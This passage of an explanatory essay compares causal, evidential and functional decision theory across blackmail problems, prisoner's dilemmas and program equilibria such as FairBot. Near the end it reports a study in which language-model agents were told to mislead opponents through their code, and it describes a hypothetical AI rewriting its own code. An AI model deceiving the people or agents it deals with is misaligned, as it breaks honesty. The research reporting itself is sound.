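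Another commenter compared the case to a lottery. While you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 on one of the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize. The ticket loses, and he asks you for the $100. Some readers felt they would owe him the money, but others pointed out that Bob is a friend and that he might do you similar favours again. The feeling of debt may depend on those facts.

A symmetrical version avoids both the friendship and the bad luck. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. If the predictor never errs, someone who always pays ends up $9,900 ahead, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. This is a stronger case for paying, because every payer gains. But a CDT agent still refuses, since paying on heads can't affect what the predictor expected her to do on tails.

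### Anyone can claim to be a predictor

When one commenter on Nesov's essay pretended to be the predictor, said the coin had landed tails and asked every reader for $100, someone replied, "I don't believe you."

The condition h(q1 − q2) > 0.01 doesn't cover this kind of liar, who never tosses a coin and asks everybody for money. If honest predictors are 99 per cent accurate, an agent whose policy is to pay gains on average $4,850 more from each honest predictor she meets than she would if her policy were to refuse. She loses $100 to each liar. She comes out ahead if she meets no more than 48 liars for every honest predictor, so at least about 2 per cent of the people who claim to be predictors must be honest.

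That proportion can itself depend on her policy. If people learn that she pays anyone who claims to be a predictor, swindlers have a reason to seek her out, and they don't need skill at forecasting. Nesov answers that she should commit to paying only in the situation he described, where she knows the predictor is honest. An updateless policy can include such a condition. For example, she might pay only a predictor with a record of giving people $10,000 on heads. This protects her only if the record is harder to fake than the claim, and Neal suggests that a predictor could bribe people to pose as past participants.

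The agent's own reliability matters too. When a commenter replaced the $100 with a demand to murder fifteen people, another answered that you would be more likely to have gone insane than to have met such a predictor. A third replied that the same could be true of meeting the predictor in the original case. If so, the agent has to allow for the chance that she is deluded when she estimates h, even if she seems to have excellent evidence that the predictor is honest.

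Commenters also imagined an honest predictor with the opposite rule, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Nesov's predictor. Let p be the probability, before the agent meets anyone, that she will meet the opposite predictor instead of Nesov's. If neither errs, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better when p is below about 0.33. One reply called the opposite predictor mere speculation once Nesov's has appeared, but an updateless agent doesn't rule it out on those grounds, so her answer can depend on predictors she never meets.

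### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, the predictor is honest and the evidence is misleading anyway. "XOR" means "exclusive or": exactly one of two statements is true. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter explaining this whole procedure and asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of the following is true:

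- The house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and she won't pay on receiving it.

If the predictor never errs, her policy determines when the letter arrives.

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Policy of refusing | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

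Let t be the probability of termites. Neither policy affects the termites, so refusing is the better policy by (1 − t) × $1,000. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also finds refusing better, but by a full $1,000, because its calculation subtracts the payment even when no letter arrives.

CDT and FDT both recommend refusing to pay, but for different reasons. Suppose an agent with termites has received the letter and refused. According to CDT, if she had paid, she would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have lost another $1,000, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. According to FDT, if she had paid, the letter would never have arrived, although she would still have had termites.

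An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because with a perfect predictor she can be certain that there are no termites if she pays and that there are termites if she refuses. EDT still recommends paying when the predictor is imperfect, as long as its accuracy is above about 50.3 per cent. For example, if 5 per cent of houses have termites and the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, the probability of termites given the letter is about 0.6 per cent if she pays and 32 per cent if she refuses. The accuracy makes no difference to what CDT and FDT recommend, because the forecast affects only the letter.

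*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) introduced the problem, using larger sums. An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter's sender asks for $100 million. An EDT agent receives the letter whenever there is no scandal, so it pays 99.6 per cent of the time. Its average loss is $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent that refuses.

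### Defences of EDT

One defence compares only the people who receive a letter. Suppose there are 1,000 homeowners who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse, and 50 houses in each group have termites. The letter reaches 950 payers, who lose $1,000 each, and 50 refusers, who lose $1,000,000 each. An agent holding the letter therefore has reason to want to be a payer. But termites are equally common in both groups, and the payers have also handed over $950,000. So the defence works only if it is right to leave out the people who got no letter, just as an EDT agent in town leaves out the travellers who died in the desert.

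Isaacs and Levinstein, who reject EDT, explain why this might not seem irrational. To work out how well you would do by performing an act, it is natural to consider only the possibilities in which you perform it. The homeowner with the letter knows that if she refuses, her house has termites. Lewis had objected that EDT amounts to "managing the news" and implies that the ostrich is rational. Ahmed replies that a truly ostrich-like theory would recommend manipulating your beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and that EDT doesn't recommend this.

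The tickle defence doesn't help here. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent pays even if she knows all her own inclinations, and even if she already expects to pay. She refuses only if she gives paying a probability of exactly zero, in which case she can't evaluate it.

*Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein, 2017) suggests a different defence. An agent who may be the predictor's simulation has to reason from a more impartial, "more updateless" position. The simulated agent sees the letter whether or not the house has termites, so the more likely the reader is to be the simulation, the weaker the evidence her choice gives about termites. But even weak evidence can justify paying, since she should still pay if refusing raises her probability of termites by more than 0.001. The defence also fails against a predictor that doesn't use simulation.

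An EDT agent could avoid the loss by choosing her policy before any letter could arrive. At that point her policy is no evidence about termites, so refusing has the higher expected utility. This solution works for an updateless version of EDT but not for the ordinary version.

Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR blackmail counts against EDT, but they prefer an example without a predictor. John's captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture him. In each of two rounds, a light matches the result 90 per cent of the time, with red indicating torture. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, whatever the coin showed. His captors erase his memory between the rounds, and he knows that he makes the same choice each time he sees red. If he pays, a red light is weaker evidence of torture, so EDT recommends paying for a less informative signal. CDT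 and FDT recommend keeping the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the argument assumes a disputed view of how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in.

LessWrong's *termite dilemma* reports that Yudkowsky objects to the name "XOR blackmail" because the scenario isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening to add any. With a real threat, the harm can depend on what the victim would do.

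### Mechanical blackmail

In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and the program then sends the agent a letter.

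A CDT or EDT agent pays when the letter arrives, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she runs the program. Either agent would have paid for a binding commitment to refuse if offered one early enough. An FDT agent compares policies, and a perfect predictor never runs the program against someone who would refuse.

For an imperfect predictor, let b1 be the chance that she runs the program against someone who would pay, and b2 the chance that she runs it against someone who would refuse. Refusing is the better policy when

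b2 × $1,000,000 < b1 × $1,000

If she always targets people who would pay, b2 must be below 0.001.

| Chance that she targets a refuser | Average loss for refusers | Average loss for payers | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.0009 | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.0011 | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $1,000 | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares use the second row to show that an FDT agent refuses even while holding the letter. They then say she pays if the chance of error is 0.011 per cent. At that rate refusers would lose only $110 on average, so she should still refuse. The figure should be 0.11 per cent, as in the third row.

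Refusing costs more on average when the blackmailer is less accurate, because each mistake costs a refuser a thousand times what she saves by not paying. If the blackmailer is equally accurate about payers and refusers, refusing is the better policy only when that accuracy exceeds 0.999. At the 99 per cent accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares give most of their predictors, refusers lose $10,000 on average and payers lose $990, so an FDT agent pays. In Newcomb's problem, accuracy only had to exceed 0.5005 for one-boxing to be the better policy.

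The threshold also depends on the size of the demand relative to the threatened loss. When the blackmailer demands $100 million and threatens a loss of $150 million, as in Soares and Fallenstein's version, refusing is the better policy only if she targets refusers less than two thirds as often as payers. Schwarz imagines an extremely reliable but not infallible blackmailer who demands $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin the agent. He says that it would be insane not to pay, because once the agent has been blackmailed, not being blackmailed "isn't on the table." If ruin costs $1,000,000, however, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer targets refusers less than one millionth as often as payers. An FDT agent would therefore pay the dollar to any ordinary human blackmailer. Schwarz's objection applies only to the rare predictor who is accurate enough to meet that threshold,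 and there the disagreement is the same as in *Bomb*.

Schwarz also points out that refusing to pay doesn't require FDT. A CDT agent with enough pride or desire for revenge would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than pay. If she values revenge at more than $999,000, refusing is her best act even after the letter arrives, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves her alone. This protects her by changing what she wants, so it doesn't settle what a purely selfish agent should do.

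### When the threatener commits first

In these cases the blackmailer waits for a forecast before she acts. She could instead set her program to run against everyone before she learns anything about them, with no way to change it later. Then b1 and b2 are equal, and no policy the agent adopts makes the threat less likely, so FDT recommends paying, as CDT and EDT do.

Soares and Fallenstein consider a related case, *retro blackmail*. A researcher obtains an AI system's original source code, and the system then has a chance to rewrite itself before she decides whether to release a virus. The virus will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. Because the system may have changed since she obtained the code, she still has to forecast whether it will pay. She avoids risk and releases the virus only if she is confident the system will pay.

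A CDT agent sees no benefit in rewriting itself to refuse, because the researcher is studying an old copy that nothing the agent does now can affect. If the agent is sure the copy would give in, it expects the virus anyway and would pay up to $49 million to avoid the change. Choosing whole policies doesn't help if the agent still evaluates them by their causal effects. A UDT agent reasons that the copy will reach the same conclusion it does, so it makes the change. The researcher foresees this from the original code and never releases the virus.

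UDT succeeds here because the researcher's decision depends on a forecast, even though the researcher got the code first. If the researcher had already arranged to release the virus regardless, a policy of refusing would cost the system an extra $50 million.

Threatening everyone can be expensive, though. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer gains $1,000 from each person who pays and loses $1,000,000 on each person who refuses, so she profits only if more than 99.9 per cent of her targets pay. With Soares and Fallenstein's amounts, more than 60 per cent must pay. A few people who always refuse could therefore make some indiscriminate threats unprofitable, but each of them would suffer the full loss if threatened anyway.

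An agent might also reply that a careful blackmailer would predict how people respond to threats she can't withdraw before committing to one. If she expected the agent to refuse even those, she would have no reason to make one, so a policy of refusing could still protect the agent. But the blackmailer can likewise adopt a policy of committing no matter what she predicts, expecting the agent to foresee this and pay. If both hold to their policies and expect the other to give way, the program runs, the agent refuses, and they both lose $1,000,000.

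## Cooperation between agents who predict each other

A blackmailer and her victim can each try to predict how the other will respond, and so can the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player may be willing to cooperate only if she expects the other to. Whether they can cooperate this way depends on what they can learn about each other and how much they would lose from a mistake.

### Lewis's argument

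Lewis treated the prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem in which the million depends on the partner's choice rather than on a prediction. He argued that this difference doesn't matter.

1. Nobody has to make a prediction. It is enough that the million depends on some process that *could* serve to predict her choice. A computer might trigger the payment without anyone forming a belief about her.
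2. One such process is to put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and watch what it does.
3. The replica doesn't have to be exact. Even a poor one gives some indication of what she will do.
4. The replica that is easiest to find is another person in the same predicament, such as her fellow prisoner.

Lewis measured the reliability of a prisoner's partner by averaging the probability that the partner defects if she defects and the probability that the partner cooperates if she cooperates. EDT recommends cooperating if the average exceeds 0.5005. Lewis thought that a prisoner should defect however alike the two are, for the same reason he would take both boxes. He also used the argument against people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too strange to teach us anything, since prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life.

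The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 that a prisoner can treat her partner's choice as a prediction of her own only if she is confident that they are alike. If she is that confident, she can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently. That leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and a choice between those two is not a prisoner's dilemma.

This assumes that the players must be very sure of their similarity, but Lewis's standard is much lower. EDT recommends cooperating even if a prisoner thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that her partner will choose as she does. That leaves a 49 per cent chance that they will choose differently, so she has to take all four outcomes seriously. Bermúdez is right that two of the outcomes are very unlikely for near-perfect twins, but the same is true of Newcomb's problem with a near-perfect predictor, where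 hardly anyone leaves with nothing or with $1,001,000. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also concludes that Bermúdez's argument fails.

Bermúdez later argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a problem of strategy between two players, while Newcomb's problem has only one player. Neal calls this a dispute about terminology, because the distinction doesn't settle what either prisoner should do, and CDT and EDT still recommend opposite choices.

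In 1985, Howard Sobel had made the narrower point that a prisoner can be almost certain that she and her partner will make the same choice without her choice being evidence of her partner's. Suppose she fully expects to cooperate and has separate grounds for expecting her partner to cooperate too. If she defected, she would still expect her partner to cooperate. The rate difference is close to zero, so EDT recommends defecting. Lewis's average already excludes this case, because the probability that her partner's choice matches hers is close to 1 if she cooperates and close to 0 if she defects, which averages about 0.5.

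### A partner who predicts everyone alike

Neal agrees that CDT and EDT conflict in the prisoner's dilemma, but thinks the dilemma is closer to his impersonal Newcomb problem, where one forecast applies to everybody. In his example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each authorised a payment of $1,000,000 to the other. On the last morning, each learns that she can replace that payment with one of $1,000 to herself. Sue may be a rough simulation of Alice, but she is just as good a simulation of any other embezzler of that type, and nobody has studied Alice in particular.

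Alice can still treat her own choice as evidence about Sue's. If she considers herself typical and doesn't know what fraction of embezzlers cooperate, then cooperating gives her some reason to think the fraction is high. Suppose she knows as much as she would from watching 2a earlier embezzlers, half of whom cooperated. In Neal's model, the probability that Sue cooperates is then

(a + 1)/(2a + 1) if Alice cooperates

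a/(2a + 1) if Alice defects

The rate difference is 1/(2a + 1). After 200 earlier cases it is about 0.005, five times the minimum at which EDT recommends cooperating at these stakes. EDT would recommend cooperating until Alice had evidence equivalent to about 1,000 cases.

Neal thinks Alice should defect, for the same reasons as in the impersonal problem. Within one population of embezzlers, the cooperators average $1,000 less than the defectors. Cooperators could average more only if there were several groups with different rates of cooperation and each embezzler met someone from her own group, but Alice can't choose her group. Neal suspects that any remaining discomfort with defecting is a moral reaction to how selfish the characters are.

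His comparison suits strangers better than twins. If Sue were a copy of Alice, Sue's choice would be a much better guide to Alice's than to another embezzler's, so the prediction would be individual. An FDT agent would also distinguish the two cases. She would cooperate with her copy, but if she and a stranger were alike only in their education, she would treat the link between their choices as a mere correlation.

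Neal makes the same argument about voting. A selfish person has almost no chance of changing the result of a large election, but under EDT her vote can be good news about how many like-minded people will turn out. Neal then describes a liberal candidate's supporter for whom it is bad news. She is both tolerant, which inclines people to be liberal, and conscientious, which inclines them to be conservative. Her decision to vote is evidence only about the turnout of other conscientious people, most of whom support the conservative. Under EDT, she should therefore stay at home to avoid learning that her opponents are voting. Under CDT, she should probably stay at home too, but only because voting takes time and is so unlikely to change the result.

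### When cooperation costs more

In Lewis's version, a prisoner gives up $1,000 for a possible million, so EDT recommends cooperating on even slight evidence about her partner. Gauthier used payoffs that require a cooperator to give up much more relative to the possible gain. Each cell gives the agent's own payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2/3 | 0 |
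| Agent defects | 1 | 1/3 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1/3 whatever her partner does, and her partner's cooperation raises it by 2/3. This is Newcomb's problem with $1,000 in the transparent box and only $2,000 at stake in the opaque one.

Suppose her partner predicts her choice with accuracy r and cooperates if she expects cooperation. The agent's expected payoffs are

cooperate: r × 2/3

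defect: r × 1/3 + (1 − r) × 1

Cooperating is better only if the accuracy r is above 3/4, which means a rate difference above 1/2. At an accuracy of 0.7, cooperating is worth 0.467 and defecting 0.533. At 0.8, cooperating is worth 0.533 and defecting 0.467.

Lewis wrote that if the stakes are unfavourable enough, it is rational to defect on any conception of rationality, though he would still call the case a version of Newcomb's problem. Neal's Alice would be in that position at Gauthier's payoffs, where a general resemblance between strangers is hardly ever enough for EDT to recommend cooperation. Her rate difference of 1/(2a + 1) exceeds the required 1/2 only if her knowledge amounts to less than one earlier case. Even if she began by treating every possible fraction of cooperators as equally likely (a = 1), the probability that Sue cooperates would be 2/3 if Alice cooperated and 1/3 if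 she defected. That difference is only 1/3, so EDT would recommend that Alice defect.

### Gauthier's conditional cooperators

Gauthier defended agents who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate and defect against everyone else. He called them constrained maximisers, and he did not want their cooperation to rest on resemblance. The other people in his model, straightforward maximisers, defect whenever doing so benefits them. He assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

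Let p be the probability that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. Let q be the probability that a conditional cooperator mistakes a defector for one of her own kind and is exploited. Let r′ be the conditional cooperators' share of the population, which has nothing to do with the accuracy r. Everyone gets at least 1/3 from an encounter unless somebody exploits them. The average payoffs are

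conditional cooperator: 1/3 + r′p × 1/3 − (1 − r′)q × 1/3

defector: 1/3 + r′q × 2/3

The conditional cooperator gains 1/3 from each successful meeting with another of her kind, and loses 1/3 each time a defector takes her in. The defector gains 2/3 from each victim. Conditional cooperators therefore do better when

p/q > (r′ + 1)/r′

*Morals by Agreement* has a more general condition. If mutual cooperation is worth u and mutual defection v, with 1 for exploiting someone and 0 for being exploited, it is

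p/q > (1 − v)/(u − v) + (1 − r′)v/[r′(u − v)]

Setting u to 2/3 and v to 1/3 turns the right-hand side into 2 + (1 − r′)/r′, which equals (r′ + 1)/r′.

| Conditional cooperators' share (r′) | p/q must exceed | Highest q they can afford if p is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.061 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.222 |
| 0.9 | 2.11 | 0.316 |

Gauthier gives the example of a population split evenly between conditional cooperators and defectors. He supposes that conditional cooperators cooperate in two thirds of their meetings with one another and are exploited in one fifth of their meetings with defectors. The ratio p/q is then 3⅓, just above the required 3, and conditional cooperators have an average payoff of 0.411, compared with 0.400 for defectors.

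The condition is hardest to meet when conditional cooperators are rare, because they seldom meet one another and nearly all their mistakes involve defectors. A small group of them might never become established unless they were very good at telling cooperators from defectors or mostly met one another. Even when nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator, p has to be twice q, because a defector gains twice as much from fooling someone as two cooperators each gain from working together.

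### Whether people can recognise cooperators

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can predict each other's cooperation in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). They let people get to know one another in groups of three and then sent them to separate rooms. Each person played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted whether each would cooperate.

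The players cooperated 73.7 per cent of the time, so someone who predicted cooperation for everybody would have been right that often. The players' own predictions were right 80.7 per cent of the time when they expected cooperation and 56.8 per cent of the time when they expected defection, which was more than twice the actual defection rate of 26.3 per cent. Frank and his colleagues estimated the probability of such accuracy arising by chance at less than one in a thousand.

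These figures also imply that players predicted cooperation for about 89 per cent of the partners who cooperated and about 60 per cent of those who defected. The difference between these rates is only 0.29, less than the 1/2 required for Gauthier's payoffs. The players' overall accuracy, about 76 per cent, is above the 3/4 standard for those payoffs, but that standard assumes equal accuracy for cooperators and defectors.

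Gauthier's condition leads to the same conclusion. If people acted on predictions like these, p would be 0.89 and q 0.60, so p/q would be about 1.5. The ratio would have to exceed 2.36 with 73.7 per cent of the population cooperating, and it must exceed 2 in any population. The players could tell cooperators from defectors, but not well enough to make conditional cooperation worthwhile at those stakes. Their accuracy would be far more than enough at Lewis's stakes, where a rate difference of 0.001 is sufficient. The comparison is rough, because someone who defected once in the laboratory may not be a defector by disposition.

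*We Can See Inside* (2016), by Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay, also reports accurate predictions after a face-to-face meeting, in games announced beforehand. People who know that a prisoner's dilemma is coming can talk about it, so a listener may be judging a promise about that game more than a general disposition to cooperate. Accuracy can also be clearly better than chance, as it was in Frank's results, and still be too low for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff.

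### Programs that cooperate with their copies

It can be much easier to predict a program from its source code than a person from their face. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program to play for her, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by changing only her own program.

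Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma when the players submit programs that can read each other's code. Tennenholtz had both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The two copies cooperate, and at Gauthier's payoffs each player gets 2/3. A player who switched to any other program would get at most 1/3, because the opponent's program would defect. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had described the same program in the 1980s.

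*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and points out that its cooperation is fragile. Two versions that do the same thing will defect against each other if their code is written differently. Listing other acceptable programs helps a little, but the programmer then has to decide in advance which programs to trust.

An obvious alternative is a program that runs its opponent's code and copies its move. But when two such programs play each other, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

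### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues avoid this regress with a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof instead of running a simulation. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof has to be in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can express facts about programs and proofs. If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

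Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This needed a proof because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, since in either case each program does what the other does. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. □A means that PA has a proof of A. PA can prove each of the following lines.

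1. □A → B, and □B → A. This is how the programs work: each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). If there are proofs of both statements, both programs cooperate.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone with a proof that both programs cooperate can extract a proof about each of them.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This combines lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

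By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Line 4 is a statement of that form, with "both programs cooperate" as S. PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, so each FairBot finds the proof in its search and cooperates.

By the theorem, PA can prove "if S is provable in PA, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. This is surprising because the claim sounds like something one should accept about any statement. The usual argument for the theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose that L is provable. Then PA can also prove that L is provable, so it can prove S, and by the theorem's assumption S is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then S". Since this is equivalent to L, PA proves L. It can then prove that L is provable, and from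 that it proves S.

Two FairBots cooperate because each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. If each program instead looked for a proof that the other would defect, and cooperated unless it found one, both would defect by the same argument.

The two FairBots don't need the same code to cooperate, as long as each can prove what the other will do. They can use different programming languages and search for proofs from different axioms, provided that both sets of axioms are strong enough for the argument above.

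FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it passes up the extra 1/3 it could gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator. To prove the second condition, it needs an extra axiom stating that PA is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against a defector requires proving that there is no proof of the defector's cooperation, which can't be proved in PA without assuming that PA is consistent.

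These programs search through infinitely many possible proofs, which no real computer can do. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that FairBots still cooperate with each other if they check only proofs up to some sufficiently large length. A bigger practical difficulty is that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program such as a large neural network, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out.

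### Cooperation by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) returns to simulation and uses randomness to stop the regress. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each run has a probability ε of ending the chain, so on average there are 1/ε runs, or 100 if ε is 0.01. The run that ends the chain cooperates, and every run before it copies that choice, so both programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to *tit for tat*, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

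A larger ε makes the simulation shorter but gives defectors more to exploit. At Gauthier's payoffs, a program that always defects against Oesterheld's gets 1 with probability ε and 1/3 otherwise, while a program that cooperates gets 2/3. Defecting doesn't pay as long as

ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 1/3 ≤ 2/3

which means that ε can be at most 1/2. If ε is 0.1, a defector averages only 0.4. The limit depends on the stakes, as the predictor's accuracy did. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which raise it to 2/3.

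In the same paper, Oesterheld examines whether programs built on different principles can cooperate. FairBot cooperates with the simulating program because it can prove that the simulator will copy it and therefore, by Löb's theorem, that the simulator will cooperate. The original PrudentBot doesn't, because it requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects, and the simulator occasionally cooperates with such a program. Oesterheld fixes this by having PrudentBot require only that the opponent defect against that program with at least some threshold probability, set no higher than 1 − ε. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs.

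Simulation works only if the simulator can run its opponent. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld's method also doesn't generally work in games with three or more players.

### Identical reasoning or a readable policy

The table lists what each kind of cooperation requires of the two parties.

| Kind of cooperation | What the players need |
|---|---|
| EDT agents in the twin dilemma | Choices similar enough that each is evidence of the other |
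| FDT agents in the twin dilemma | Decision functions that are the same or closely related |
| CliqueBot | Identical source code |
| FairBot and PrudentBot | Code about which the other program can prove the relevant facts |
| Oesterheld's simulator | Code that the other program can run |
| Gauthier's conditional cooperators | Dispositions that others can recognise often enough |

Only the first three depend on the players being alike. Twins can cooperate without reading anything, provided they know how similar they are. FairBot and Oesterheld's simulator reason quite differently from each other but still cooperate, because each can find out the other's policy.

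A follower of CDT can also achieve cooperation with a readable policy if she chooses the program before her opponent reads it, because her choice then causally affects what the other program does. If she expects to face FairBot, she gets 2/3 by submitting FairBot and 1/3 by submitting a defector, so CDT recommends FairBot. Barasz and colleagues describe the dilemma with exchanged source code as analogous to Newcomb's problem, but the analogy is closer for the program than for the person who submits it. A program that followed CDT once it was running would treat its opponent's choice as fixed and defect. If FairBot could prove this, it would defect too.

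### Policies that language models can read

Most real policies are neither short programs nor easy to prove things about. Two recent papers use language models to read them instead.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still right 84.2 per cent of the time, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by their labels.

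Both figures are above 3/4, but like the accuracy in Frank's experiment, they combine cooperative and uncooperative strategies, so they don't determine the rate difference. The task is also easier than the one FairBot faces, because a reader can know that a program cooperates with unconditional cooperators without knowing whether it will cooperate with *her*. The models were also significantly worse at predicting strategies that involve chance, so they may be less able to recognise a program like Oesterheld's.

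Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model, Kimi K2, write programs over ten rounds of play, showing it its opponent's previous program each time. They told some agents to mislead opponents through their code where it helped. These agents tried to exploit their opponents more often than the other agents did, but did not do substantially better than those opponents.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each strategy is a short document in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, reads the other's document and either splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all. The players later swap roles. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires.

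The value of money in this game grows with its logarithm, so a dictator who shares loses less value than the recipient gains. With a sum of 60, the recipient gains about 5.07 times what the dictator loses. Sharing is therefore worthwhile if it raises the probability that other dictators share by at least about 0.2, which is equivalent to a predictor accuracy of 60 per cent. The required accuracy is lower than with Gauthier's payoffs but far higher than with Lewis's.

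Glass ran a tournament in which nine strategies played against each other and themselves. "Mirror", which shares with anyone who would share with it, came first. Eight of the nine strategies shared with Mirror when they were the dictator. Five shared with "Generous", which always shares, and only Generous shared with "Selfish", which never does. With a sum of 60, Glass's scoring formula gives Mirror about 59 points, Generous 48 and Selfish 40. The other seven strategies were conditional, and Selfish would have done better in a population with more unconditional sharers.

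Some of the conditional strategies also differ in how they treat Generous. The "cooperation coalition" refuses to share with anybody who shares with exploiters, so it takes everything from Generous. "Chivalry" treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an unconditional sharer, so it takes everything from the coalition. The coalition and Chivalry take from each other even though each can read the other's exact policy, while the other five conditional strategies share with both.

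Mirror's rule has the same ambiguity as FairBot's. When two copies meet, sharing and taking both fit the instruction to do what the other would do. Löb's theorem determines the outcome for FairBot, but here the outcome depended on the language model, which chose sharing. Glass acknowledges that a language model reading the strategies will sometimes misjudge a cooperative one. With a sum of 60, a strategy loses about five times as much when a dictator wrongly refuses to share with it as when it shares with someone who didn't deserve it.

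## How decision theorists compare the theories

Glass's tournament ranked strategies by the points they scored. Defenders of a decision theory often argue for it similarly, by showing how much money its followers would make. The table applies this test to the main cases so far, using the payoffs given earlier. It assumes that the predictor is 99 per cent accurate in both forms of Newcomb's problem and in Parfit's hitchhiker, errs once in 10²⁴ predictions in *Bomb*, and never errs in the other cases with a predictor. It also assumes that lesions and termites are equally common among the followers of each theory.

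| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT | Whose followers end up richer on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box | EDT and FDT, by $979,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb problem | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | FDT, by $979,010 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | FDT, by $979,010 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | EDT and FDT, by $999,000 |
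| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke | CDT and FDT, by $1,000 |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | CDT and FDT, by up to $1,000 |
| Mechanical blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse | FDT, by $1,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | FDT, by $4,950 |
| *Bomb* | Right | Right | Left | FDT, by about $100 |
| Death in Damascus | Either city | Stay | Stay | EDT and FDT, by about $0.50 |
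| Death in Damascus with a random coin for sale | Don't buy | Buy | Buy | EDT and FDT, by $499 |

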